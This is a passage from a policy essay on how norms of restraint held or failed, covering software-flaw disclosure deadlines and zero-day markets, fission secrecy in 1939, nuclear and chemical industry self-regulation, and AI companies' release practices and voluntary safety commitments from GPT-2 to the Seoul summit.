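In 2014 Google set up and funded Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in any company's software. The team set a stricter deadline, giving makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In early 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Such rigidity looks petty in a single case, but it gave makers good reason to believe that the next deadline would be enforced. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five exceptions in 12 years.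 If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days.

Between 2000 and 2014, the best-known disclosure deadline doubled from 45 days to 90, although far more people were looking for flaws by the end. The deadline should have become shorter if it depended only on how many people could find flaws. In those years it depended more on how quickly large software makers could produce a fix and whether they believed the finder would publish.

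### The market for undisclosed flaws

The norm never covered everyone. A flaw that the software's maker has not fixed, called a zero-day, is worth a lot to criminals, police forces and spies. Herr and colleagues observed that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for one than the maker will. Brokers introduced researchers to government and corporate buyers, typically for 15% of the price. The few public prices are rough because they come mostly from people who were trying to make a sale.

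| Year | What was for sale | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A flaw in a common Linux program | $50,000 | Sold by the researcher Charlie Miller |
| 2012 | Exploits for Apple's iPhone software | $100,000 to $250,000 | Range given by a broker |
| 2013 | An exploit for iOS 7 | $350,000 | Not sold; a rival team got there first |
| 2013 | The rival team's exploit | $1 million | Reported sale to a Chinese company |

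By 2017 the broker Zerodium was advertising payments of over a million dollars for iPhone exploits. Prices rose as Apple's software became harder to break, which suggests that the skill needed to break the best-defended targets stayed scarce even as more people hunted for ordinary flaws. Demand from governments probably rose too, so price is only a rough guide to scarcity.

Secrecy also hampered sellers. Miller said an acquaintance's deal collapsed because the maker fixed the flaw while the two sides were still negotiating the price. Sellers can't prove that nobody else knows about a flaw, and it's hard to let a buyer inspect one without giving it away.

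The norm's coverage is therefore unknown. Cencini and colleagues cited an estimate that finders keep up to 17.3% of flaws to themselves, but it came from a model of how people communicate, and they cautioned that there is no good way to count secrets. Governments that hold flaws have their own procedures. In the United States, several agencies weigh each flaw's value for spying against the danger of leaving the public exposed. Criminals have no such procedure, and the norm protects people from them only when someone who follows the norm finds the flaw first and users install the fix in time.

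### How soon someone else finds the same flaw

The rediscovery rate is the share of flaws that a second, independent party finds within a given period. It measures how scarce knowledge of a flaw is. If rediscovery is rare, a government that keeps a flaw secret exposes the public to little extra danger. If it is common, others will soon find the flaw too, and secrecy mainly delays the fix.

Whether reporting flaws does any good depends partly on how often someone else would have found them. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, doubted that reporting helps. He argued that if nobody else would have found a flaw, reporting it protects nobody, and the fix shows attackers where to look on machines that have not been updated. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied with data from Microsoft's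 bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited more than one finder just under 8% of the time.

Two larger studies appeared in 2017 and seemed to disagree. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, took 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016 and compared them with what had become public. Herr and colleagues instead took 2,679 serious flaws from the records of four open-source products and counted how many had been reported by two different parties.

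| Source | Sample | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 private exploits | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year, 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 flaws in Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | 472 flaws in Firefox, 2012–2016 | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 flaws in Android, 2015–2016 | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | 57 flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library, 2014–2016 | 3.5% |

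The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to keep a secret. If the yearly rate is r and stays constant, the chance that nobody else has found a flaw after five years is

(1 − r)⁵

which is 74% at RAND's rate and 29% at the rate for Android.

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. RAND's exploits were the sort a government might use, and most attacked closed software, mainly Microsoft's. Flaws reported to a software maker include many that are easier to find, and more people search software that has a bounty. The teams also differed on who counted as a second finder. For RAND, someone had to find a flaw from the private collection and make it public. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties that found the same flaw, and one of them could be Google's own automatic testing system.

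Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND's measure doesn't quite match critics' worry about secrecy, which is that a hostile agency will find the same flaw and also keep quiet. No public record can capture that. Herr and colleagues' figures also miss unreported finds, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out and criminals don't report flaws at all. The researchers thought their rates were probably too low, but they had to lower their first estimates for Chrome and Firefox after discovering that some apparent duplicates came from one person or one machine reporting twice.

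RAND's own figures also imply a higher yearly rate than its headline 5.76%. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public, using a model in which the yearly risk is constant. That risk would end about 13% of exploits each year, more than double the headline rate. The lifetime estimate used only 127 of the exploits and left out flaws in abandoned software that no maker will ever fix, which may partly explain the difference. A yearly rate of 13% would be well within the range of results from Herr and colleagues, so the two studies may disagree less than people assumed.

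Brown of Exodus, a company that sells zero-days, thought even that was too low. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quoted him as putting the average shelf life closer to one year and the maximum at three. He had some interest in a short figure, because his customers need replacements when an exploit stops working. But RAND also found that exploits bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

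*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery to judge whether finding and fixing flaws is worthwhile. It examined records for Firefox and Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and concluded that the work is clearly worthwhile because it leaves attackers with flaws that are harder to find. This counts against Rescorla's doubt, at least for these two well-funded browsers.

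A second party had reported 9.5% of the flaws in Chrome and 20.2% of those in Android within 90 days of the first report, and 6.9% and 13.9% within a month. As a rough estimate, reducing a maker's deadline from 90 days to 30 would therefore have avoided only about 30% of the rediscoveries that happened within the 90 days, and most of the others happened too early for any practical deadline to prevent.

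### Flaws found by AI, and reports written by it

All of these estimates predate AI models that can find flaws, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. Two people who run the same model on the same code are likely to find some of the same flaws, so the rates from 2017 are probably too low for 2026.

Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that Project Zero had changed its rules because AI had made it more likely that several parties, including malicious ones, would find the same flaw. Her team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. Three a week would be about 150 a year.

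From 2021, Project Zero gave users up to 30 extra days to install a fix before it published details of the flaw, but it has now dropped this allowance. Attackers can use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and find the flaw so quickly that Silvanovich treats the delay between a fix and an exploit as roughly zero. Withholding the details after a fix therefore protects almost nobody, and may make users think they are safe when they aren't. The new rule also ends negotiations with software makers over whether a fix is good enough to earn an extension, which the team no longer has time for.

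| From | Project Zero publishes after |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | 90 days |
| 2 February 2027 | 60 days |
| 3 January 2028 | 30 days |

This is by far the clearest case in the history of disclosure of a capability's spread shortening the secrecy a norm requires. The norm survived, in that finders still tell the maker first, but the maker will get a third as much time before the flaw is made public.

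Reports that described no real flaw were a separate problem, especially for volunteers. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program used in a vast number of devices. In July 2025 he wrote that only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year described a real flaw. At that rate, volunteers who spend an hour on each report would work twenty hours to find one real flaw.

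Stenberg tried most of the tools communities use to discipline members. According to the Linux news site LWN, he added a form asking people whether they had used AI. They answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. In January 2026 curl ended its bounty.

Stenberg blamed people more than AI, since anyone could now send in a plausible report with almost no effort and hope for a payment. The bounty had worked because it reached strangers whom nobody could shame, but it failed because nobody could shame them out of sending careless reports either. Before AI, writing a convincing report took some work, which kept most careless strangers out without any need for a rule.

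Larger organisations with more money were affected too. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the bounty for its open-source software, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The pause covered only part of Google's bounties and was meant to be temporary. Google had warned in March of a surge of reports about trivial or imaginary flaws, while its executives were praising AI as a way to find real ones (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*).

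A maintainer who must check twenty reports to find one real flaw has less time to fix it, just as the deadline for fixing it is getting shorter. Shepherd (2026), in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, pointed out that the new limits will apply to open-source maintainers as well as to companies. The threat to publish a flaw works on a company because it can hire more engineers. An unpaid maintainer often can't, and if the fix isn't ready on day 30, users are mostly the ones harmed.

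## Self-regulation by physicists and companies, 1939 to 2000

Most frontier developers are companies competing for the same customers, so hobbyists and academics may be a poor guide to how they will behave. The nuclear physicists of 1939 are a closer comparison because they were racing one another to publish, and some of them hoped to found an industry. Companies in nuclear power and chemical manufacturing later tried to regulate themselves. These groups ranged in size from two laboratories to about 160 firms, and they differed even more in what happened to a member that did not comply.

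### Two laboratories and one secret

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, the resulting chain reaction might power a city or a bomb. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee, had worried about this since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately and publish nothing. Enrico Fermi of Columbia University answered "Nuts!" to this proposal, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976).

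Only two groups were then doing the crucial experiment to find out whether fission releases enough neutrons, Fermi and Szilard at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he later recalled telling him that nobody should publish if neutrons appeared. In Weart's summary, the letter suggested only that somebody should perhaps take steps to prevent publication, and promised a cable if anyone agreed on any. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris that he thought every nuclear laboratory was working on fission, and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

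The number of neutrons released per fission was still unpublished and could be kept secret. The Columbia physicists had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, but Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would postpone printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

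Joliot-Curie's group refused. It first replied that the plan was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported that the Washington group had found neutrons. Szilard explained that those were different neutrons, which appear seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction, but Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish anyway.

The news report therefore can't have been the main reason. The French believed in open science, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If another group broke it, the French would lose the credit for their discoveries, which they needed to raise money for industrial nuclear power. They also thought a bomb was many years away, since nobody had yet seriously considered separating out the rare form of uranium a bomb requires.

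OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, dates the effort's collapse to this refusal. Columbia released its papers, and in April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

Having few groups with a capability helps sustain a norm only if those groups know how few they are and believe one another's promises. The French wrongly believed that laboratories everywhere were doing the same experiment, so they behaved as they would have among many rivals. Their case is therefore somewhat weaker evidence against the view that scarcity sustains norms. But they also distrusted the pact, even though Weisskopf had told them that Columbia was holding back its papers.

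### The journals in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while Americans mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee to organise secrecy, but an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. So Szilard kept persuading people one at a time. He held back his calculations for a reactor, and Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realise it did.

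This approach failed in June 1940, when two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of neptunium, the first step on Turner's route, because they hadn't seen how their work related to fission. A norm that leaves each author to judge what is dangerous will fail in cases like this, even when authors are willing to comply.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Academy of Sciences' research council, asked journal editors to send him every paper related to fission before they printed it. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. The withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission,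 without any government involvement.

The number of capable groups had not fallen, since sensitive results were now coming from Columbia, Princeton and Berkeley. The 1939 plan had also included protection for authors' claims to priority. The war probably helped Breit more than the journальs' cooperation did. Editors sent him everything, and physicists needed the journals to get credit, but editors had seemed willing to help in 1939 too. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The war had also silenced the European groups, so no foreign rival was left to spoil the plan by publishing first.

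Weart thought that American secrecy might have changed the course of the war. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and Columbia kept their measurement secret. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to deuterium, which they never had enough of. Weart's suggestion is conjecture, since nobody knows whether the Germans would have believed the American measurement.

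### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in detail.

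INPO inspects every site every two years. Each team has about 20 members. A third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only. They spend two weeks at the plant, where they watch the operators in simulator exercises, and several more weeks preparing and writing up their findings. Inspectors who run reactors themselves are hard to fool, and they take what they learn back to their own plants.

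INPO then grades the site from 1 to 5. It does not publish the grades, but once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives (26 of them in 2011) in a private room and tells them every site's grade.

| Grade | Share of sites | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Congratulations in front of the whole conference, and lower insurance premiums |
| 2 | 40% to 50% | Only the chief executives hear the grade |
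| 3 or 4 | 10% to 15% | For a 4, the chief executive must explain the result on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Shutdown |

The grades also affect what plant owners pay to insure their property. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, may look at the grades and charges top-rated sites less. No owner has ever left INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its coverage.

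The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can impose a heavier penalty. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. INPO's letters and repeat visits did not fix the problems. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Utilities took INPO much more seriously after that. Peer pressure alone had been weaker. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, notes in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that some members challenged INPO during its first five years.

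The utilities accepted all this because an accident at one plant would hurt every owner. Wallace counted 100 cancelled plants after Three Mile Island and no new licence for 32 years. The commentator Devanney adds that federal liability law had in effect made the owners insure one another. Each owner therefore had a reason, like the members of a rocket club, to want the others policed, even if it would have preferred that the others pay for it.

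A typical plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the 1980s and almost none by 2011, and workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Wallace credited INPO, but every utility joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was also regulating the same plants. Safety also saved utilities money. An INPO executive quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. Norms like these, which save companies money, are easier to keep than norms that require them to give up a product.

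Critics have doubted both INPO and the regulator. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, the watchdog group POGO accused the NRC of letting significant safety problems fester for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists asked whether INPO could be impartial when the industry pays for it. Keeping INPO's grades confidential probably makes plants more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the critics are right.

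INPO now has to deal with more companies that want to build reactors. Camacho found in April 2026 that every American utility with a nuclear plant was still a member, but only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reported in November that five reactor designs had achieved a chain reaction since June. Some newcomers may join later, especially if insurers insist. One told Camacho that it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its rules for small reactors. The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. INPO could therefore lose coverage and some of its outside support at the same time, which would make it hard to tell which loss caused any harm that followed.

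### Responsible Care

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Chemical companies concluded that one firm's accident damaged them all, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry did fall from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded by making a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

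The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but in the first decade it expelled none for failing to follow the practices.

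King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

American plants above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is and added up each plant's releases for the year:

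E = Σ w_c × e_c

Here e_c is the pounds of chemical c released, and w_c is 1 divided by the size of spill of that chemical, in pounds, that the law treats as an emergency. A pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. To avoid penalising a company for being large or for working in a polluting industry, King and Lenox predicted what a plant of the same size and line of business would release that year. They scored each plant by how far its actual figure was above or below the prediction. A firm improved if its plants' average score fell from one year to the next.

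The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so members were improving, but no faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant. It stopped being significant when King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between firms, but that method can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period. It's safer to conclude that the programme failed to speed up members' progress than that it did harm. Members had also started out dirtier than similar firms, which fits the suspicion that some joined to improve their image.

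The programme covered more than routine pollution. Economists who later studied plants up to 2001 also found that membership increased pollution, but found that it reduced accidents. The programme may therefore have done more to reduce the danger that prompted it than King and Lenox's result suggests.

The association added outside checks in response to criticism. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the findings, an association official replied that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with independent verification. Quality Digest also attributed the change to the law, which had come to require much of what Responsible Care did. In 1988, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements, but by 2002 only 25% did.

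From 2005, members needed certification from an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants over the same years in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

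Auditors may have made so little difference because they checked whether a company had carried out the programme's requirements, which were mostly about management, so a company could pass and still pollute. The association had also always been reluctant to punish its members, whatever the findings. Outside auditors for AI companies could have the same problem. King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from government or campaign groups.

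### Numbers and sanctions

Sanctions may not be the only reason INPO had a better record than Responsible Care. INPO also had far fewer members, and King and Lenox pointed out that government regulation had reduced competition among utilities. Chemical companies competed more freely, and antitrust law restricted how severely their association could punish them.

In the fission case, two laboratories could not keep a secret between them, so having few holders is not enough to produce restraint. The effect of sanctions is less certain. INPO's inspectors had the most influence after the NRC closed a plant, while outside audits with little penalty behind them seem to have achieved almost nothing in the chemical industry. This suggests that inspections work best when an outsider can punish a bad result. However, none of these groups had thousands of members, so these cases don't show whether the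 same penalties would work on that scale.

A fair objection is that these cases are hand-picked. This matters little for the claim that few holders are enough, because one clear counterexample refutes it. It matters much more for the claim that sanctions help. The National Commission described two other failures that also suggest sanctions help. In 2004 American regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and in 2008 the regulators' chairman ended it as "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities, which had built INPO, also adopted a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and the federal environmental regulator stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. But the commission chose these examples to argue that self-policing needs government behind it, so they aren't a random sample either.

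Another objection is that reactors are harder to copy than AI models. A reactor stays at a known site under a federal licence, and its owner needs insurance. The commission doubted that INPO's approach would work unchanged even in offshore drilling, where companies are more varied, move from place to place and guard their technology from rivals. An AI developer that keeps its model on its own computers is still somewhat like a utility, because a regulator or insurer can find it and it has a business to lose. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model may not be findable or have a business to lose. The neutron count that Joliot-Curie's group published in April 1939 is a closer precedent for anything people can copy, because no later agreement could make it secret again.

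## Voluntary commitments by AI companies, 2019 to 2024

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, and the model could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. The company published a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion, but not the training data or training code.

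OpenAI did not expect to keep the capability to itself for long. It acknowledged in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that some researchers could already reproduce the work. OpenAI hoped that withholding the model would at first limit who could publish a similar one and give the field time to discuss what its rules should be. It called the decision an experiment and said that biotechnology and cybersecurity had debated the same problem for years.

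### Nine months with GPT-2

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a staged release for its language model GPT-2. It published progressively larger versions and gave a few research partners access to the larger ones, while other groups were developing comparable models.

| 2019 | OpenAI published | What others could do |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
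| May | 355 million | Many groups could train a model as good as this one |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and two students published a full-sized copy |
| November | 1.5 billion | Others had published larger models |

For six months the other groups mostly held back too. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. The start-up Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had also adopted staged releases. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

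That same month two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published theirs. They had no previous experience with language models. They adapted code from another project and used computing power from Google that would have cost about $50,000 to rent. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that so many people could do the same that secrecy was pointless, and that defenders needed large models to detect the text such models generate.

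This looks very much like the unilateralist's curse, since most groups decided against publishing, but one group published and so overrode the others' decisions. The students weren't reckless, and they may well have been right. Leahy's change of mind shows that persuasion could work on someone who didn't answer to a company, but preventing publication required persuading every group that was able to publish.

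The copy's effect on OpenAI's decision to publish the full model that November is harder to judge. In May, OpenAI had cited other groups' progress as a reason for releasing the 355-million-parameter version. But by August it already planned to publish the full model within a few months, and in November it said it had kept to this plan even though larger models were now available. It also said that its monitoring had found no strong evidence of misuse, and that readers rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than that of the version already public (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72). The copy probably removed any reason to wait longer but wasn't the main reason for the release.

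*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) is OpenAI's account of its staged release of GPT-2. It concedes that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy once the smaller model and a description of it were public, and notes that the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide. OpenAI had not known in February 2019 how quickly anyone else would catch up, and it mostly failed to find out afterwards because laboratories keep unpublished work private, a problem physicists also faced in 1939.

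Researchers disagreed about whether the delay had achieved anything. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the delay hadn't been particularly useful, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Cohen thought the delay had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. As with recombinant DNA, the danger may have been too small for the episode to show whether restraint prevents harm. It does show how briefly a capability can stay scarce, since two students could reproduce what OpenAI had thought worth withholding only six months earlier.

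### Selling access instead of publishing

From June 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text to OpenAI's computers and gets text back, so the model's parameters never leave the company.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of publishing them. The sales would pay for its research, the models were too expensive for most people to run, and the company could respond to misuse, whereas it could never withdraw a published model. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live and cut off uses such as harassment and spam.

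When people use a model through an API, every request goes through the developer, which can cut them off. As with the factory-made rocket motor, the safer product was also the one its maker could sell, so OpenAI no longer gave up anything by showing restraint. Four years later, OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it and Microsoft had caught and cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models. It argued that they could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. The reasoning is sound, though OpenAI had a commercial interest in the conclusion. In the same document, OpenAI predicted that the abilities of the best models of the day, which few organisations had at first, would "eventually proliferate widely".

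OpenAI published the parameters of some of its other models, including Whisper, which transcribes speech. The norm of controlled access applied to a company's most capable models, and it depended on every company that could build such a model preferring to sell access over publishing its parameters.

### The Llama releases

Some companies tried an intermediate approach and lost control of their models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how, in 2022, Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers. The model's parameters leaked 12 days later.

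In February 2023, Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that within days someone had posted a link to the complete model on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) that Meta should have anticipated this. They reported that LLaMA would write a message in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, which OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to do. They also acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field.

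The leak of Meta's model would have been predictable even if nearly all the researchers were trustworthy. Suppose each recipient of a model independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it. OpenAI had four partner organisations for GPT-2, so the chance of at least one leak would be about 2%. With 500 recipients, it would be about 92%. The senators asked Meta how many people it had approved for access.

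Meta then stopped trying to restrict access. On 18 July 2023 it released Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). According to the senators, Meta's chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to its commercial success. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it had much less to lose than OpenAI from giving a model away.

Very few companies could build such models in 2023. When the White House described the industry's frontier that July, it named four text models, each from a different company. So controlled access broke down while the capability was still scarce, because one capable company had different interests from the rest. That counts against the view that having few developers is enough to sustain the practice. But the practice held where the capability was scarcest, since Llama 2 was not among the four models and the companies that made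 those four kept them behind APIs.

### The White House commitments

Three days after releasing Llama 2, Meta joined six other companies in making a set of promises to President Biden's administration. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Test models for dangerous abilities before release, using both staff and outsiders
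2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments
3. Protect unreleased model parameters from hackers and disloyal staff
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws
5. Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
7. Carry out research on risks to society
8. Use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer

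The companies set themselves no deadline and intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text contained no penalty for breaking a promise, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that it did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. But the White House described the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations, so the companies, like the biologists in 1977, had some reason to behave well while Congress decided what to do.

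The commitments were narrower than they looked. The ones about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released. A company whose new model only matched the leaders' therefore took on no new duties for that model, even though capabilities spread when companies catch up in this way. For the eight companies that signed in September, the White House changed the rule to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. The promise to protect parameters applied only to unreleased ones, so Meta could sign it in the same week that it made Llama 2's parameters freely available.

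### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and the British and South Korean governments announced them. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in MLex, 2025).

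| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 7 American companies, July 2023 | 16 companies from several continents, May 2024 |
| Later signatories | 8 in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | 4 by February 2025 |
| Deadline | None | Safety framework due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

The Seoul promise was stronger as written, because it set a deadline and, in the extreme case, required a company to give up a product. But each company chose its own thresholds, so a lenient company could comply and still release almost anything. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar weakness. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* also noted that the promise of transparency excluded details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets.

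Seven of the 16 signatories were from outside the United States: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. The UK government highlighted the Chinese and Emirati signatures. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, had joined by the Paris summit. So in 2024 the Seoul norm already covered some of the companies most likely to spread frontier capabilities, including developers that publish their models' parameters.

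Many signatories did not do what they had agreed to. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise by the deadline. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, applied a looser standard and listed the companies that had published a framework. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12, among them Meta and xAI. According to the late-2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the 20 signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published something that fell short of a framework for severe risks.

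Among the original 16 signatories, seven of the nine American companies had published a framework, compared with three of the seven others. Signing did little to get a company to follow the norm if nobody near it was likely to complain. The numbers are too small to support a much stronger conclusion, and a company without a published framework may still take precautions.

### Scoring the White House commitments

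Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the most careful attempt to measure compliance. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the original wording, such as whether a company limits access to its model's parameters to staff who need it. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

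| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

The average for all 16 companies was 53%. They did worst on protecting model parameters. Wang and colleagues gave the average for that commitment as 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which received zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed results. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero and no developer of a leading model scored above 67%.

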